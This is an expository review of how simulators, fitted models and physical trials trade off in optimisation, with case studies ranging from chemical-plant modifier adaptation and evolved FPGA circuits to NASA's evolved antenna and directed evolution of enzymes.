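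A simulator helps more if its errors are large and confined to a few places. Qu and colleagues assume that for every combination of state and action, the simulator is either exactly right or wrong by at least a known amount, and that the learner can reach every combination in reality. The learner first uses real samples to find the faulty combinations, then collects further samples only for those. If 50 combinations out of 1,000 are faulty, the second stage needs about a twentieth of the usual samples, and the number needed for the first stage doesn't rise as the target loss gets smaller. By this reasoning, a drawer catch missing from a simulator could be easier to handle than a slightly wrong friction setting, because the catch matters in only a few states while friction matters in nearly all of them.

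A safer way to combine the data is to use the simulator to reduce the noise in real measurements without biasing them. Suppose an engineer wants to know a gait's average speed over many kinds of floor but can do only 20 real runs. The 20 floors may happen to be unusually slippery. The engineer can simulate the gait on those same floors and on many thousands of others. If the simulated average on the 20 floors is 3 cm/s below the simulated average over all floors, the sample was probably unlucky, and the engineer can correct the real average upwards. If the simulator makes every gait 10 cm/s too fast, the error cancels, because the correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

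Statisticians call this a *control variate*, and Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, apply it to RL. In general form:

estimate = real average − λ × (simulated average on the same cases − simulated average over all cases)

The estimate is right on average for any λ and any simulator, however bad. With the best λ, its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the plain real average, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. The simulator's absolute predictions therefore don't need to be accurate. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to 19% of its original value, about the same reduction as doing five times as many real runs. A correlation of 0.5 cuts it only to 75%.

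By contrast, mixing simulated data into the real data pulls the result towards what the simulator alone would give. Hemo and colleagues acknowledge that mixing often works surprisingly well with carefully tuned proportions, but it fails when the simulator is very inaccurate. A policy visits some states more often in the simulator than in reality, and the proof of their own guarantee assumes that the learner has the ratio. Their method can remove the randomness in which situations come up, but not the randomness in how the real system responds to an action. It matched or beat mixing in the paper's experiments, which used benchmark tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo rather than physical robots.

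### Fitting a model to real trials

Engineers can also start with real trials, fit a model to the results, and work out a policy from that model. This is *model-based* learning. *Model-free* learning uses the same trials to improve the policy, or its estimates of how good each action is, without predicting what happens next. Both use real data, so they can be compared by how much they need.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares the two kinds of method on a classic problem in control engineering. The state is a list of n numbers. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control inputs, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in the states and inputs. The model-based method estimates the linear function from recorded transitions, then calculates with the estimate as if it were exact.

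The model-based method did better in both comparisons. In predicting the cost of running a given controller, a standard model-free method had a squared error about n times as large on one family of problems, where n is the number of state variables. With 16 state variables, it would therefore need roughly 16 times as much data. In finding a good controller, the model-free method needed more data by several factors of the number of state variables and inputs. Tu and Recht proved this second result for a simple family of problems, in which control effort adds nothing to the cost and the inputs can cancel the state completely. A rough explanation for the factor of n is that each real step gives the model n new numbers to fit, while the model-free method learns from a single cost.

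*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the model is a table of how often each action led to each next state. Model-based methods achieve the best possible sample efficiency whether the learner can query any state at will, must learn by acting, or has only a fixed set of records. Standard versions of Q-learning, a popular model-free method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward, are less efficient in some cases. It is not known whether any model-free method can always match the model-based ones while keeping its lower memory use.

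Both results depend on a model that can represent the real system. Tu and Recht fit a linear model to a system that really is linear, and a table of frequencies can represent any set of transition probabilities. With enough data, such a model becomes exact. If the model's structure doesn't match the system, some error remains however much data there is, and Dann and colleagues' guarantee includes a term for it. This is consistent with a rule of thumb among practitioners, which Tu and Recht mention, that model-free methods need more samples but generally end up with better policies because no model biases them.

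A hypothetical example shows how the more accurate method can change with the number of trials. If the squared errors differ by a factor of 16 in the system with 16 state variables, the errors differ by a factor of 4. Suppose they are 1/√N for the model-based method and 4/√N for the model-free one after N trials, and that the system is slightly non-linear, which adds a permanent 0.05 to the model-based error. The model-based method is more accurate for the first 3,600 trials, and the model-free method is more accurate after that. If the permanent error is only 0.005, the crossover comes at 360,000 trials. At 200 trials a day, reaching the crossover takes 18 days in the first case and almost five years in the second.

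## Experiments on plants and physical devices

A permanent model error limits what more data can achieve. Chemical engineers have dealt with such errors for decades, since their plants rarely behave exactly as the equations predict. When a plant runs for months, they can make many corrections. They can change a setting, wait for the plant to settle, measure the result and use it to choose the next setting. Methods that repeat these steps to raise profit or reduce costs are called *real-time optimisation*.

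### Refitting the model

Industry most often uses a *two-step approach*. Engineers adjust the model's parameters until its predictions match the plant's latest measurements, then calculate the best settings for the updated model and apply them to the plant. They repeat both steps until the settings stop changing. This can find the plant's best settings if some set of parameters makes the model correct. Under structural mismatch, no set of parameters does, and the procedure can stop at settings that aren't the best for the plant.

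The usual test case is a chemical reactor that T. J. Williams and R. E. Otto described in 1960. Substances A and B react to form C, which reacts with more B to form the products P and E. Some P reacts with C to form a waste product, G. The operator controls the temperature and the flow of B. In most studies, a simulation with all three reactions serves as the plant, while the optimiser uses a two-reaction model that omits C.

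Bonvin's *Real-Time Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* shows that the two-step approach misses the plant's optimum on this reactor. According to Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, this happens even though the refitted model predicts the concentrations very well. The fit depends on how much of each substance comes out at the current settings, but the best settings depend on how profit changes when the settings change. A model can predict the concentrations accurately and still be wrong about how profit changes. The approach can settle at the plant's optimum only if the parameters that fit best there also put the model's own optimum there, and the fitting step doesn't ensure this.

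*Economic MPC with modifier adaptation using transient measurements* (Oliveira-Silva, de Prada and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much profit can be lost. It tested a controller that optimised the two-reaction model and used measurements to estimate the reactor's state and disturbances. Unlike the two-step approach, the controller did not adjust the reaction parameters, some of which were also wrong. It settled at 307 litres of B per minute and 79.8 °C, where the model on its own predicts a profit of about €11,259, but the simulated plant made about €8,686. When the controller also used the plant's measured response to changes in the settings to correct the model, the plant's profit rose to about €11,593.

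The model therefore overestimated the profit from its chosen solution by 30%, but it also underestimated the best profit the plant could make. As in Boettiger's fishery, an accurate forecast (here €8,686) would still leave the plant a quarter short of that best profit.

Comparisons like this isolate the effect of model error well. Both controllers have the same reactor, prices and available settings, and researchers can calculate the simulated plant's true optimum from its equations. But researchers also choose how the plant differs from the model, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about the average factory.

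In *Assessing the Reliability of Different Real-Time Optimization Methodologies*, Mendoza, Graciano and colleagues (2015) compared the two-step approach with three methods that measure the plant's response to changes. They used many simulated runs of the same reactor with random noise and disturbances. They found that the two-step approach can be reasonably reliable if the model is flexible enough to imitate the plant's local behaviour, the fitting method suits the noise, and the data are informative enough. They recommend the other methods only when the gap between the predicted and real optimum is large and the measurements have little noise. An engineer who knows that a model is structurally wrong therefore still needs to find out how far its optimum is from the plant's.

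### Correcting the model's slopes

*Modifier adaptation* leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects its slopes, meaning the rates at which the predicted cost changes as each setting changes. With several settings, the set of slopes is the *gradient*. Write P(u) for the plant's cost at setting u, M(u) for the model's cost, and P′ and M′ for their slopes. At the current setting u₀, engineers measure the plant's slope and add the difference between the two slopes to the model:

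corrected cost = M(u) + [P′(u₀) − M′(u₀)] × (u − u₀)

Engineers then find the setting that minimises the corrected cost, apply it to the plant and measure again. At u₀ the corrected model has the same slope as the plant, so if the corrected cost is lowest at u₀ and no limit restricts the choice, both slopes must be zero there. Engineers treat limits, such as a maximum temperature, in the same way, but correct the predicted value as well as the slope. The 2016 review by Marchetti and colleagues includes the general theorem that if the procedure converges, the point it reaches satisfies the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the procedure will converge, or that the point will be the best of several local optima.

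Suppose the plant's cost at setting u is (u − 3)² and the model's is 2(u − 1)² + c, where c is the only parameter that engineers can fit. The plant's best setting is 3. At u = 1 the plant's cost is 4, so the two-step approach sets c to 4, and the model then predicts the cost there exactly. But changing c moves the whole curve up or down without moving its lowest point sideways, so the recommended setting stays at 1 however often the engineers refit.

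Modifier adaptation from the same starting point gives:

| Setting u | Plant's slope | Model's slope | Correction | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | −6 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | −1 | 6 | −7 | 2.75 |

The distance to the best setting halves each time. In general, for quadratic costs like these, each round multiplies the distance by:

1 − (plant's curvature / model's curvature)

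Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 2 for this plant and 4 for this model. If the model's curvature is less than half the plant's, the multiplier falls below −1 and the settings move further from the plant's optimum each time. With a model cost of 0.4(u − 1)² + c, for instance, the settings go 1, 6, −1.5, 9.75. Engineers usually guard against this by moving only part of the way to the recommended setting. In this example, moving halfway each time gives 1, 3.5, 2.875, and the settings converge.

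The model's cost must curve the right way, even if the model is otherwise inaccurate. If it curves downwards where the plant's cost curves upwards, the corrected model has no minimum near the plant's, and the optimiser moves towards an extreme setting. Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020) call this requirement *adequacy* in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*. Engineers can guarantee it by using a model with a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) cost and strictly convex limits.

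*Online Model Maintenance in Real-time Optimization Methods* (Matias and Jäschke, 2020) gives an example in which inaccurate models still predict the optimum perfectly. The plant's cost is 10(u − 2)², and the three models replace the 10 with 0.1, 7 and 80. All three predict the best setting, u = 2, although the first underestimates every cost a hundredfold and the third overestimates it eightfold. These errors would still affect modifier adaptation if it started from any other setting. By the formula above, the model with 7 converges quickly, the one with 80 covers an eighth of the remaining distance each round, and the one with 0.1 diverges unless the engineers take less than a fiftieth of each recommended step.

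On the Williams-Otto reactor, all six variants of modifier adaptation in the 2016 review reach the plant's optimum. But *Output Modifier Adaptation with Filter-Based Constraints* (Papasavvas and Francois, 2020) shows that the result depends on prices. With two of the three sets of prices tested, the two-reaction model is inadequate for the standard method. The paper's own version, which also applies the plant's limits to the partial step, converged when it moved 60% of the way to the recommended setting but not when it moved 70%. Settings tried along the way can also break a limit even if the final one respects it, which on a real plant could ruin product or damage equipment.

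At the opposite extreme, engineers can do without a model of the process. In the 1950s the statistician George Box proposed *evolutionary operation*, in which a factory's staff make small, planned changes to the settings during normal production. They repeat the same pattern of changes until the differences in results stand out from the noise, then move the settings in the better direction and begin again. Because the changes are small, the product remains saleable and each trial costs little, but progress is slow. Marchetti and colleagues note that modifier adaptation may also converge with no model or a very crude one, but takes many more rounds than the single round it needs with a perfect model.

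### The price in extra trials

No instrument measures a plant's slope directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to change one input slightly, let the plant settle, measure the cost again and divide the change in cost by the change in the input. Each round therefore takes one extra plant trial per input, or two for a more accurate estimate. If a plant takes 30 minutes to settle, a round with one extra trial per input takes an hour and a half for two inputs and five and a half hours for ten, including the starting trial.

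Noise makes the slope harder to estimate. If each measurement can be off by 0.02 and the input changes by 0.1, the estimated slope can be off by 0.4. A larger change in the input reduces this error but measures the average slope over a wider range. In the illustration above, estimating the plant's slope by raising u by 1 would make the procedure stop at 2.5 instead of 3, while raising it by 0.1 would make it stop at 2.95. The guarantee of reaching the plant's optimum therefore depends on how accurately the slope is measured.

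Engineers can save trials by reusing measurements from earlier rounds, running identical units side by side with one input altered in each, or taking measurements before the plant has settled. Oliveira-Silva and colleagues used early measurements on the simulated reactor, which takes about 30 minutes to respond to a change, and reached the optimum in about 50 minutes, or 60 with noisy measurements. A version that counted the reactor's continuing drift as an effect of the latest change ended up at the wrong settings.

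Another option is to use a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to learn the difference between the plant and its model from past trials and help choose the next trial. Tests in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) suggest that starting from an ordinary process model is still worthwhile, as it made the method much more reliable.

Modifier adaptation needs slopes, which limits where engineers have tried it. Most applications in the 2016 review have fewer than five inputs. Only five applications involved real equipment, four in laboratories and one, a leaching process, in industry. All the applications need a plant that settles or a process that repeats in similar runs. Simulated tests remain common. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) still compares methods on the simulated Williams-Otto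 reactor, and describes its examples as a proof of concept.

### A fuel cell, a kite and a half-real reactor

If a plant's best settings lie where several limits meet, engineers may not need to measure slopes. The 2020 paper by Marchetti and colleagues describes such an experiment on a commercial fuel-cell system that generates up to 1.5 kW of electricity from natural gas. The optimiser controlled the electric current and the flows of fuel, air and cooling air. Calculations with a simplified model indicated that four limits or targets would fix all four inputs at the optimum, so slopes would not be needed. The researchers used a simpler method called *constraint adaptation*. Every five minutes, they measured the errors in the model's predictions of power, voltage and temperatures, shifted the predictions by those amounts and optimised again.

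At a constant output of 1 kW, electrical efficiency rose from about 55% to 64.5% in half an hour, then fell to 64% as the system warmed up. At a higher power demand, different limits determined the optimum. The model was needed mainly to predict which limits applied, and a rough model was good enough for that. The experiment compared the system only with its own starting point and did not include the two-step approach, so it does not show that refitting the model would have done worse.

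The second experiment in the paper flew a 2.5 m² kite in figures of eight on a 35-metre line to find the path that made the line pull hardest. Kites like this could one day generate electricity. The researchers had a model that was good enough to steer the kite but too simple to predict the pull. An earlier description of the path had 40 adjustable numbers, far too many to measure how the pull changed with each one in gusty wind. The researchers therefore used the model to work out which combinations of these numbers mattered most, and kept two, related to the path's height and shape. They averaged the pull over seven loops before each update to reduce the noise.

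For the first seven minutes the kite followed a fixed path and pulled with an average of about 80 kg. Once modifier adaptation was on, the average rose to about 135 kg. The kite then returned to the original path for five minutes and the pull fell back to its earlier level, which makes it less likely that a change in the wind caused the improvement. An objective gap remains because the experiment measured pull on a line of fixed length, which generates no electricity.

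Oliveira-Silva and colleagues compared control with and without slope corrections on a plant with a real tank, pumps, heaters and water. A computer simulated the chemistry and set the heaters to give off the heat the reactions would have produced. The controller's model left out one of the three reactions and simplified the cooling. Without the corrections, the controller used about 11 litres of coolant a minute and made a profit of €26.7 to €28.4 a minute (a 99% confidence interval). With them, it used about 6 litres and made €32.1 to €33.5, a gain of about 20%. In a second test, with a temperature limit added, the gain was about 130%. Unlike the fuel-cell experiment, this one compared two methods that differed only in the corrections, on the same equipment.

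### Physical neural networks

Running one extra trial per input is impractical when a system has thousands of inputs. Researchers face this problem when they train *physical neural networks*, in which a physical device, such as a laser crystal, an electronic circuit or a vibrating plate, does part of the computation that a neural network normally does in software. To train the device, they adjust many settings until it gives the right answers.

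One way to train a physical device is to do all the training in a computer model of it and then copy the settings across. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, compared this with a method they call *physics-aware training*. For each training example, they ran the real device and measured how far its output was from the correct answer. They then used the computer model only to estimate how each setting should change to reduce that error, so one real run gave an update for every setting.

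Physics-aware training measures the error on the device and takes the slopes from the model, whereas modifier adaptation measures the slopes on the plant and takes the curvature from the model. Training can reach the target even when the model's slopes are wrong. Suppose a hypothetical device has one setting, u, and its output is 2u, while the model predicts 3u + 1 and the target is 10. Training in the model alone ends at u = 3, where the real output is 6. Physics-aware training keeps adjusting u until the real output is 10, so it ends at u = 5. The model's slope is 3 instead of 2, which affects the size of the steps but not where they end.

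The main comparison tested how well a device that sends laser pulses through a crystal could recognise spoken vowels. Settings trained purely in a computer model of the device were about 40% accurate on the real device, while physics-aware training reached 93%. The model matched a single pass through the crystal well, but the network used several passes in a row, and small errors built up from one to the next. Physics-aware training avoids this because each pass starts from the real output of the one before. On a standard handwritten-digit test, the method reached 97% with the laser system combined with some digital processing, 93% with an electronic circuit and 87% with a vibrating plate.

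With many settings, the model's slopes can be wrong in more harmful ways than in the example. A small step reduces the real error only if the model's direction is within 90 degrees of the best one. Physics-aware training therefore needs a model accurate enough to give roughly the right direction, and it is not guaranteed in general to reach the device's optimum. Some later methods do not use a model. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) review them in *Training of physical neural networks* and conclude that physical networks are still small laboratory demonstrations and that no training method has yet matched ordinary software training on large models.

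### Tuning numerical libraries

Scientific software spends much of its time multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. A fast program divides them into blocks that fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and the best block size differs between machines. To find a good block size, ATLAS, which builds libraries for this kind of calculation, generates many versions of the code, times each on the machine where it will run, and keeps the fastest. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, traditionally calculate the block size from a model of the processor instead.

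In *A Comparison of Empirical and Model-Driven Optimization*, Yotov, Li and colleagues (2003) found that code tuned by a model ran about as fast as code tuned by timing on three types of computer. They replaced the search in ATLAS with formulas that calculate the block sizes and related values from machine features such as cache size. The same code generator produced both versions, so any difference in speed could come only from the chosen values. Many experts had assumed that models could not compete because modern processors were too complicated to describe with simple formulas.

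The result is unsurprising because the model only has to pick good values, not predict running times accurately. Engineers also designed the processor, so they know how its main parts work. Few people understand a reactor with unknown side reactions or a kite in gusty wind that well. The comparison also covers only one well-understood type of calculation, and a model of a less regular program might do worse.

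The tie was not exact on every machine. In *Think Globally, Search Locally* (2005), Yotov, Pingali and Stodghill reported that relying on the model could mean a loss of 10 to 20%, even for matrix multiplication. They closed the gap by refining the model and then timing real runs with values close to those it gave. This took far fewer runs than searching the whole range.

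## Case reports of circuits, machines and enzymes improved by testing real copies

Formulas could replace the timing runs in ATLAS because engineers understand the processors they design. They understand *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs) just as well, at least when people use them as intended. An FPGA is a chip made of many small cells, and software can change what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. A model that treats every cell's output as exactly 0 or 1 works well if the circuit follows certain rules, mainly that a clock controls any loop that feeds a cell's output back into its own input. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex dropped these rules and had an evolutionary algorithm test every candidate circuit on a physical chip.

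### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a capacitor to time the incoming waves, but Thompson provided neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of either tone lasts around a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

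*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how the cells were connected. The algorithm began with 50 random strings. In each trial, a computer loaded one string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best string and bred 49 new ones by mixing and slightly altering the better strings. A trial took about five seconds, so the 250,000 or so trials took two to three weeks.

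Testing real circuits still required careful scoring. An earlier scoring method checked only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, and it failed because it did not reward small improvements. Without a further correction, circuits that passed the input straight to the output scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best one roughly copied its input, and by generation 4,100 the output was clean. The output did not visibly change over the next 900 generations.

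To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values and left each one fixed if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 cells remained unfixed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, although nothing used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

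Nobody has fully explained how the circuit measures time. The best guess is that a small, unintended store of electric charge builds up or drains away during each wave and alters the delays that follow. Thompson and a colleague later simulated the circuit in detail and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart. So the search on the physical chip found a solution that neither the digital model nor the more detailed electrical simulation contained.

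### Overfitting to one chip

To check whether the solution depended on that particular piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 area of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original area, the best circuit again got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

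Temperature also affected the circuit's performance. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that had occurred during its evolution. Outside that range, at 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, its output flickered for one of the two tones.

A statistical model *overfits* when it matches accidents of its training data that won't recur in new data. A search can overfit to a real device in the same way. If someone wants a circuit that works on a thousand chips but tests it on only one, that chip is a model of the other 999, and the differences between them create a dynamics gap. Repeating a trial on the same chip averages out measurement noise, but not the chip's peculiarities.

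Thompson's proposed remedy was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. The formula for picking the best option by an imperfect score gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose candidates' average scores over all chips have a standard deviation of 1, and that each candidate also gains or loses a random amount on each chip, with a standard deviation of d. If the search uses the average over k chips, then:

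correlation of score with average performance on all chips = 1 / √(1 + d²/k)

With d = 1, testing on one chip gives a correlation of 0.71, and testing on ten raises it to 0.95, assuming the chips' peculiarities are independent. If all ten run off the same unusual power supply, the search can still produce a design that depends on it.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) tested how well circuits transfer between newer chips. They first loaded a hand-designed *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, onto four chips of the same model, and it ran on all of them at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a very different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the evolved circuit's frequency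 greatly until the output stopped, but the circuit recovered once the chip cooled. This was only one evolved circuit, but the narrow range of the hand-designed circuit's frequencies shows that the chips differed only modestly and that the evolved circuit was unusually sensitive to those differences.

Such sensitivity does no harm if the circuit will only run on the device that tested it. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe filters for mobile phones whose components vary slightly from imperfect manufacturing. Evolving each filter's settings separately corrects for that filter's faults, so manufacturers can use cheaper components and throw away fewer units. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes a similar idea for spacecraft electronics, in which the algorithm runs again on the same hardware when heat or cold degrades a circuit, and finds a configuration that works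 at the new temperature.

### The oscillator that became a radio

A search on real hardware can also come to depend on objects around the device. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors joined by a grid of programmable switches. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but this circuit had none. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the algorithm no basis for selecting among them. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

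Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to pass for stable oscillation. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. The output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits also rose when someone moved a hand close to them.

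Layzell wanted the circuit to generate a signal, but the score measured only its output. This is an objective gap, and testing on real hardware did not close it. A simulator would have prevented this failure, since few people would think to include radio waves from the computer on the next desk. Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, so they point out instead that whoever writes a simulator must decide in advance which influences to include, and a search inside it can never discover a sense for anything left out.

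Even the successful oscillators were fragile. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Circuits in an earlier experiment had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because current was leaking to earth through the instrument.

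Simulation helped explain the oscilloscope problem, because such a circuit worked in simulation when Layzell represented the oscilloscope by a resistor. But the ten-transistor oscillators failed in simulation even after Layzell added all the stray capacitance that the physical circuit was likely to have. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) argues that circuits evolved in a simulator are also unlikely to work once built, because simulators model transistors accurately in the arrangements that engineers normally use, whereas an unconstrained search tends to produce other arrangements. Roboticists have had the same problem with evolved controllers.

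Few case reports give a success rate, such as ten successes in 20 runs. Most describe one success, so the usual rate is unknown. Thompson's paper, for example, covers one long run, done after earlier scoring methods had failed. Such reports also seldom include a comparison with equal effort spent on a model.

### Testing shapes in air and steam

Engineers ran searches like this on physical objects long before reconfigurable chips existed. In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, put a folding plate in a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least drag. They expected the search to end with a flat plate, but it got stuck on an S-shaped fold when they changed one variable at a time or followed the direction of steepest improvement. Rechenberg suggested making small random changes to the whole shape and keeping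 only those that reduced the drag. This worked and became the first *evolution strategy*, an early type of evolutionary algorithm.

The answer for the plate was already known from theory, so that experiment mainly tested the search method. Schwefel then used the method to search for the internal shape that would give the most thrust in a jet nozzle carrying a mixture of liquid and gas. No simulation model was available for this problem.

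TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* explains how Schwefel made physical trials practical. He built each nozzle from conical segments 10 mm long that fitted together smoothly on the inside, so a list of diameters described the whole nozzle. In each round he changed the diameters at random in 2 mm steps, sometimes added or removed a segment, and kept the new nozzle if it performed better than the old one. The nozzle had to start 32 mm wide and narrow to 6 mm, but its length and the rest of its profile could change. The search produced a strange-looking shape that performed surprisingly well.

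Schwefel had no model, so choosing real trials was easy. The segments mattered almost as much, because he could have tested far fewer candidates if he had needed to machine each one from a solid block.

### An antenna evolved in a simulator

Antenna designers, by contrast, have very good models. In the early 2000s a team at NASA used evolutionary algorithms to design an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites. The antenna had to fit in a space about 15 cm across, work at two frequencies, and send and receive well over a wide range of angles. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first designs, which each had four identical arms of bent wire. One algorithm allowed the arms to branch and built them by following short programs of commands such as "turn" and "add a wire".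 The other changed the coordinates of the bends directly.

NEC4, a standard electromagnetic simulator, scored every candidate. The branching algorithm had a population of 200, so testing real antennas would have meant bending, soldering and measuring 200 of them for each generation.

The team also protected the search against the simulator's errors:

- They scored each branching design several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score, so that a design that worked only if made perfectly would lose.
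- They asked for slightly more signal strength than the mission required, to leave a margin for error.
- To save time, they simulated the antenna above an infinite metal surface instead of the satellite, and then checked the best designs on a surface with the size and shape of the satellite's top.
- They built the two best antennas and tested them.

Lohn and colleagues report that the branching antenna met the mission's requirements in a test chamber. The measured signal reflection was slightly above the limit, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They estimate that the design and first prototype took three person-months, compared with five for a contractor's conventional antenna for the same mission. They didn't repeat the runs to find out how reliably the algorithms succeed.

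NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* adds that the mission's requirements changed while the antennas were in flight tests. The team evolved new designs with only minimal changes to its algorithms, and the satellites launched with evolved antennas on 22 March 2006. The simulator made it easy to change the problem and search again, which would have been much slower with physical trials.

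The simulator was good enough because the equations for radio waves around metal wires are well known and apply to strangely bent wires as well as straight ones, so the model still worked when the search reached unusual shapes. In Thompson's circuit, by contrast, unusual arrangements brought in effects that the digital model left out. The team could predict the remaining sources of error for the antenna, such as imprecise bends and the simplified satellite, and allow for them. The antenna also only had to meet set thresholds, so it didn't have to be the best possible.

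### Directed evolution of enzymes

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Each is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and their order determines how the chain folds and what it does. *Directed evolution* improves an enzyme by repeating four steps:

1. Copy the enzyme's gene with random errors.
2. Put the copies into bacteria or other cells, which make the different variants.
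3. Measure how well each variant does the desired job.
4. Use the gene of the best variant as the starting point for the next round.

In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold used directed evolution to make subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks down other proteins, work in a solvent that normally almost disables it. The best variant had ten changes and was 256 times as active in that solvent as the original.

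Testing real variants improved enzymes faster than design from theory did, because small errors in a predicted energy barrier cause large errors in the predicted speed of a reaction. The speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, comparable to one weak hydrogen bond, changes the predicted speed tenfold. Calculations on whole proteins could easily be wrong by that much, but a laboratory could measure thousands of real variants side by side without knowing why any of them worked.

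Enzymes also largely avoid the trouble Thompson had with chips, because two molecules with the same sequence are interchangeable. The search can still overfit to the test conditions, and the objective gap remains. Protein engineers say that you get what you screen for. If they measure activity on a convenient substitute chemical, they may get an enzyme that excels at processing the substitute rather than the intended chemical.

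Researchers have used a simple reaction, the Kemp elimination, to measure progress in designing enzymes by computer. In 2008 Daniela Röthlisberger and colleagues designed enzymes for it by computer and then improved one by directed evolution. In 2013 Rebecca Blomberg and colleagues reported a much better enzyme, which also began as a computer design. In 2025 Dina Listov and colleagues designed one that needed no directed evolution.

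| Enzyme | Rounds of directed evolution | Efficiency (per molar per second) | Top speed (reactions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 design | 0 | 12 | 0.02 |
| The same design, evolved | 7 | 2,600 | 1.4 |
| Blomberg and colleagues' enzyme | 17 | 230,000 | 700 |
| Listov and colleagues' design | 0 | over 100,000 | 30 |

Efficiency here is how fast the enzyme works when its starting material is scarce, and top speed is how fast it works when the material is plentiful. The 2025 design comes within about a factor of two of the best evolved enzyme in efficiency, but its top speed is more than 20 times slower. Its designers combined fragments of natural proteins with calculations of the energy of their atoms, and still had to make the candidates in the laboratory to learn which worked. The Kemp elimination is an unusually simple reaction, so the gap may be wider for other reactions.

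Models that learn from data have changed directed evolution. A search that adds one change at a time can miss two changes that help only in combination, and a protein of 300 amino acids has about 16 million possible pairs of changes, compared with 5,700 single changes. In 2025 Jason Yang, Arnold and colleagues addressed this by training a model on each round of measurements. They used its predictions, and the uncertainty of those predictions, to choose which variants to make next. They applied the method to five interacting positions in an enzyme, which allow 3.2 million combinations. In three rounds they tested about 0.01% of these and raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%.

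That was one enzyme, chosen because it would be difficult to improve by ordinary directed evolution. In a broader comparison, also from 2025, Francesca-Zhoufan Li and colleagues replayed different search methods on 16 existing sets of protein measurements. Learned models gave the largest advantage over ordinary directed evolution on the sets where directed evolution did worst, particularly when the researchers started from variants that another model rated as promising and retrained the learned model as new measurements came in.

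## Experiments on the transfer of simulator-trained policies to real robots

Robots are harder to simulate than NASA's antenna. The equations for rigid-body motion are reliable, like those for the antenna, but the equations for friction, impacts and gears are much rougher. A policy trained in a simulator may come to depend on any of these rougher equations.

### How roboticists found the reality gap

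In the early 1990s, researchers who wanted to evolve robot controllers expected to do so mostly in simulators. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He pointed out that real sensors give fuzzy readings at best, and often completely wrong ones.

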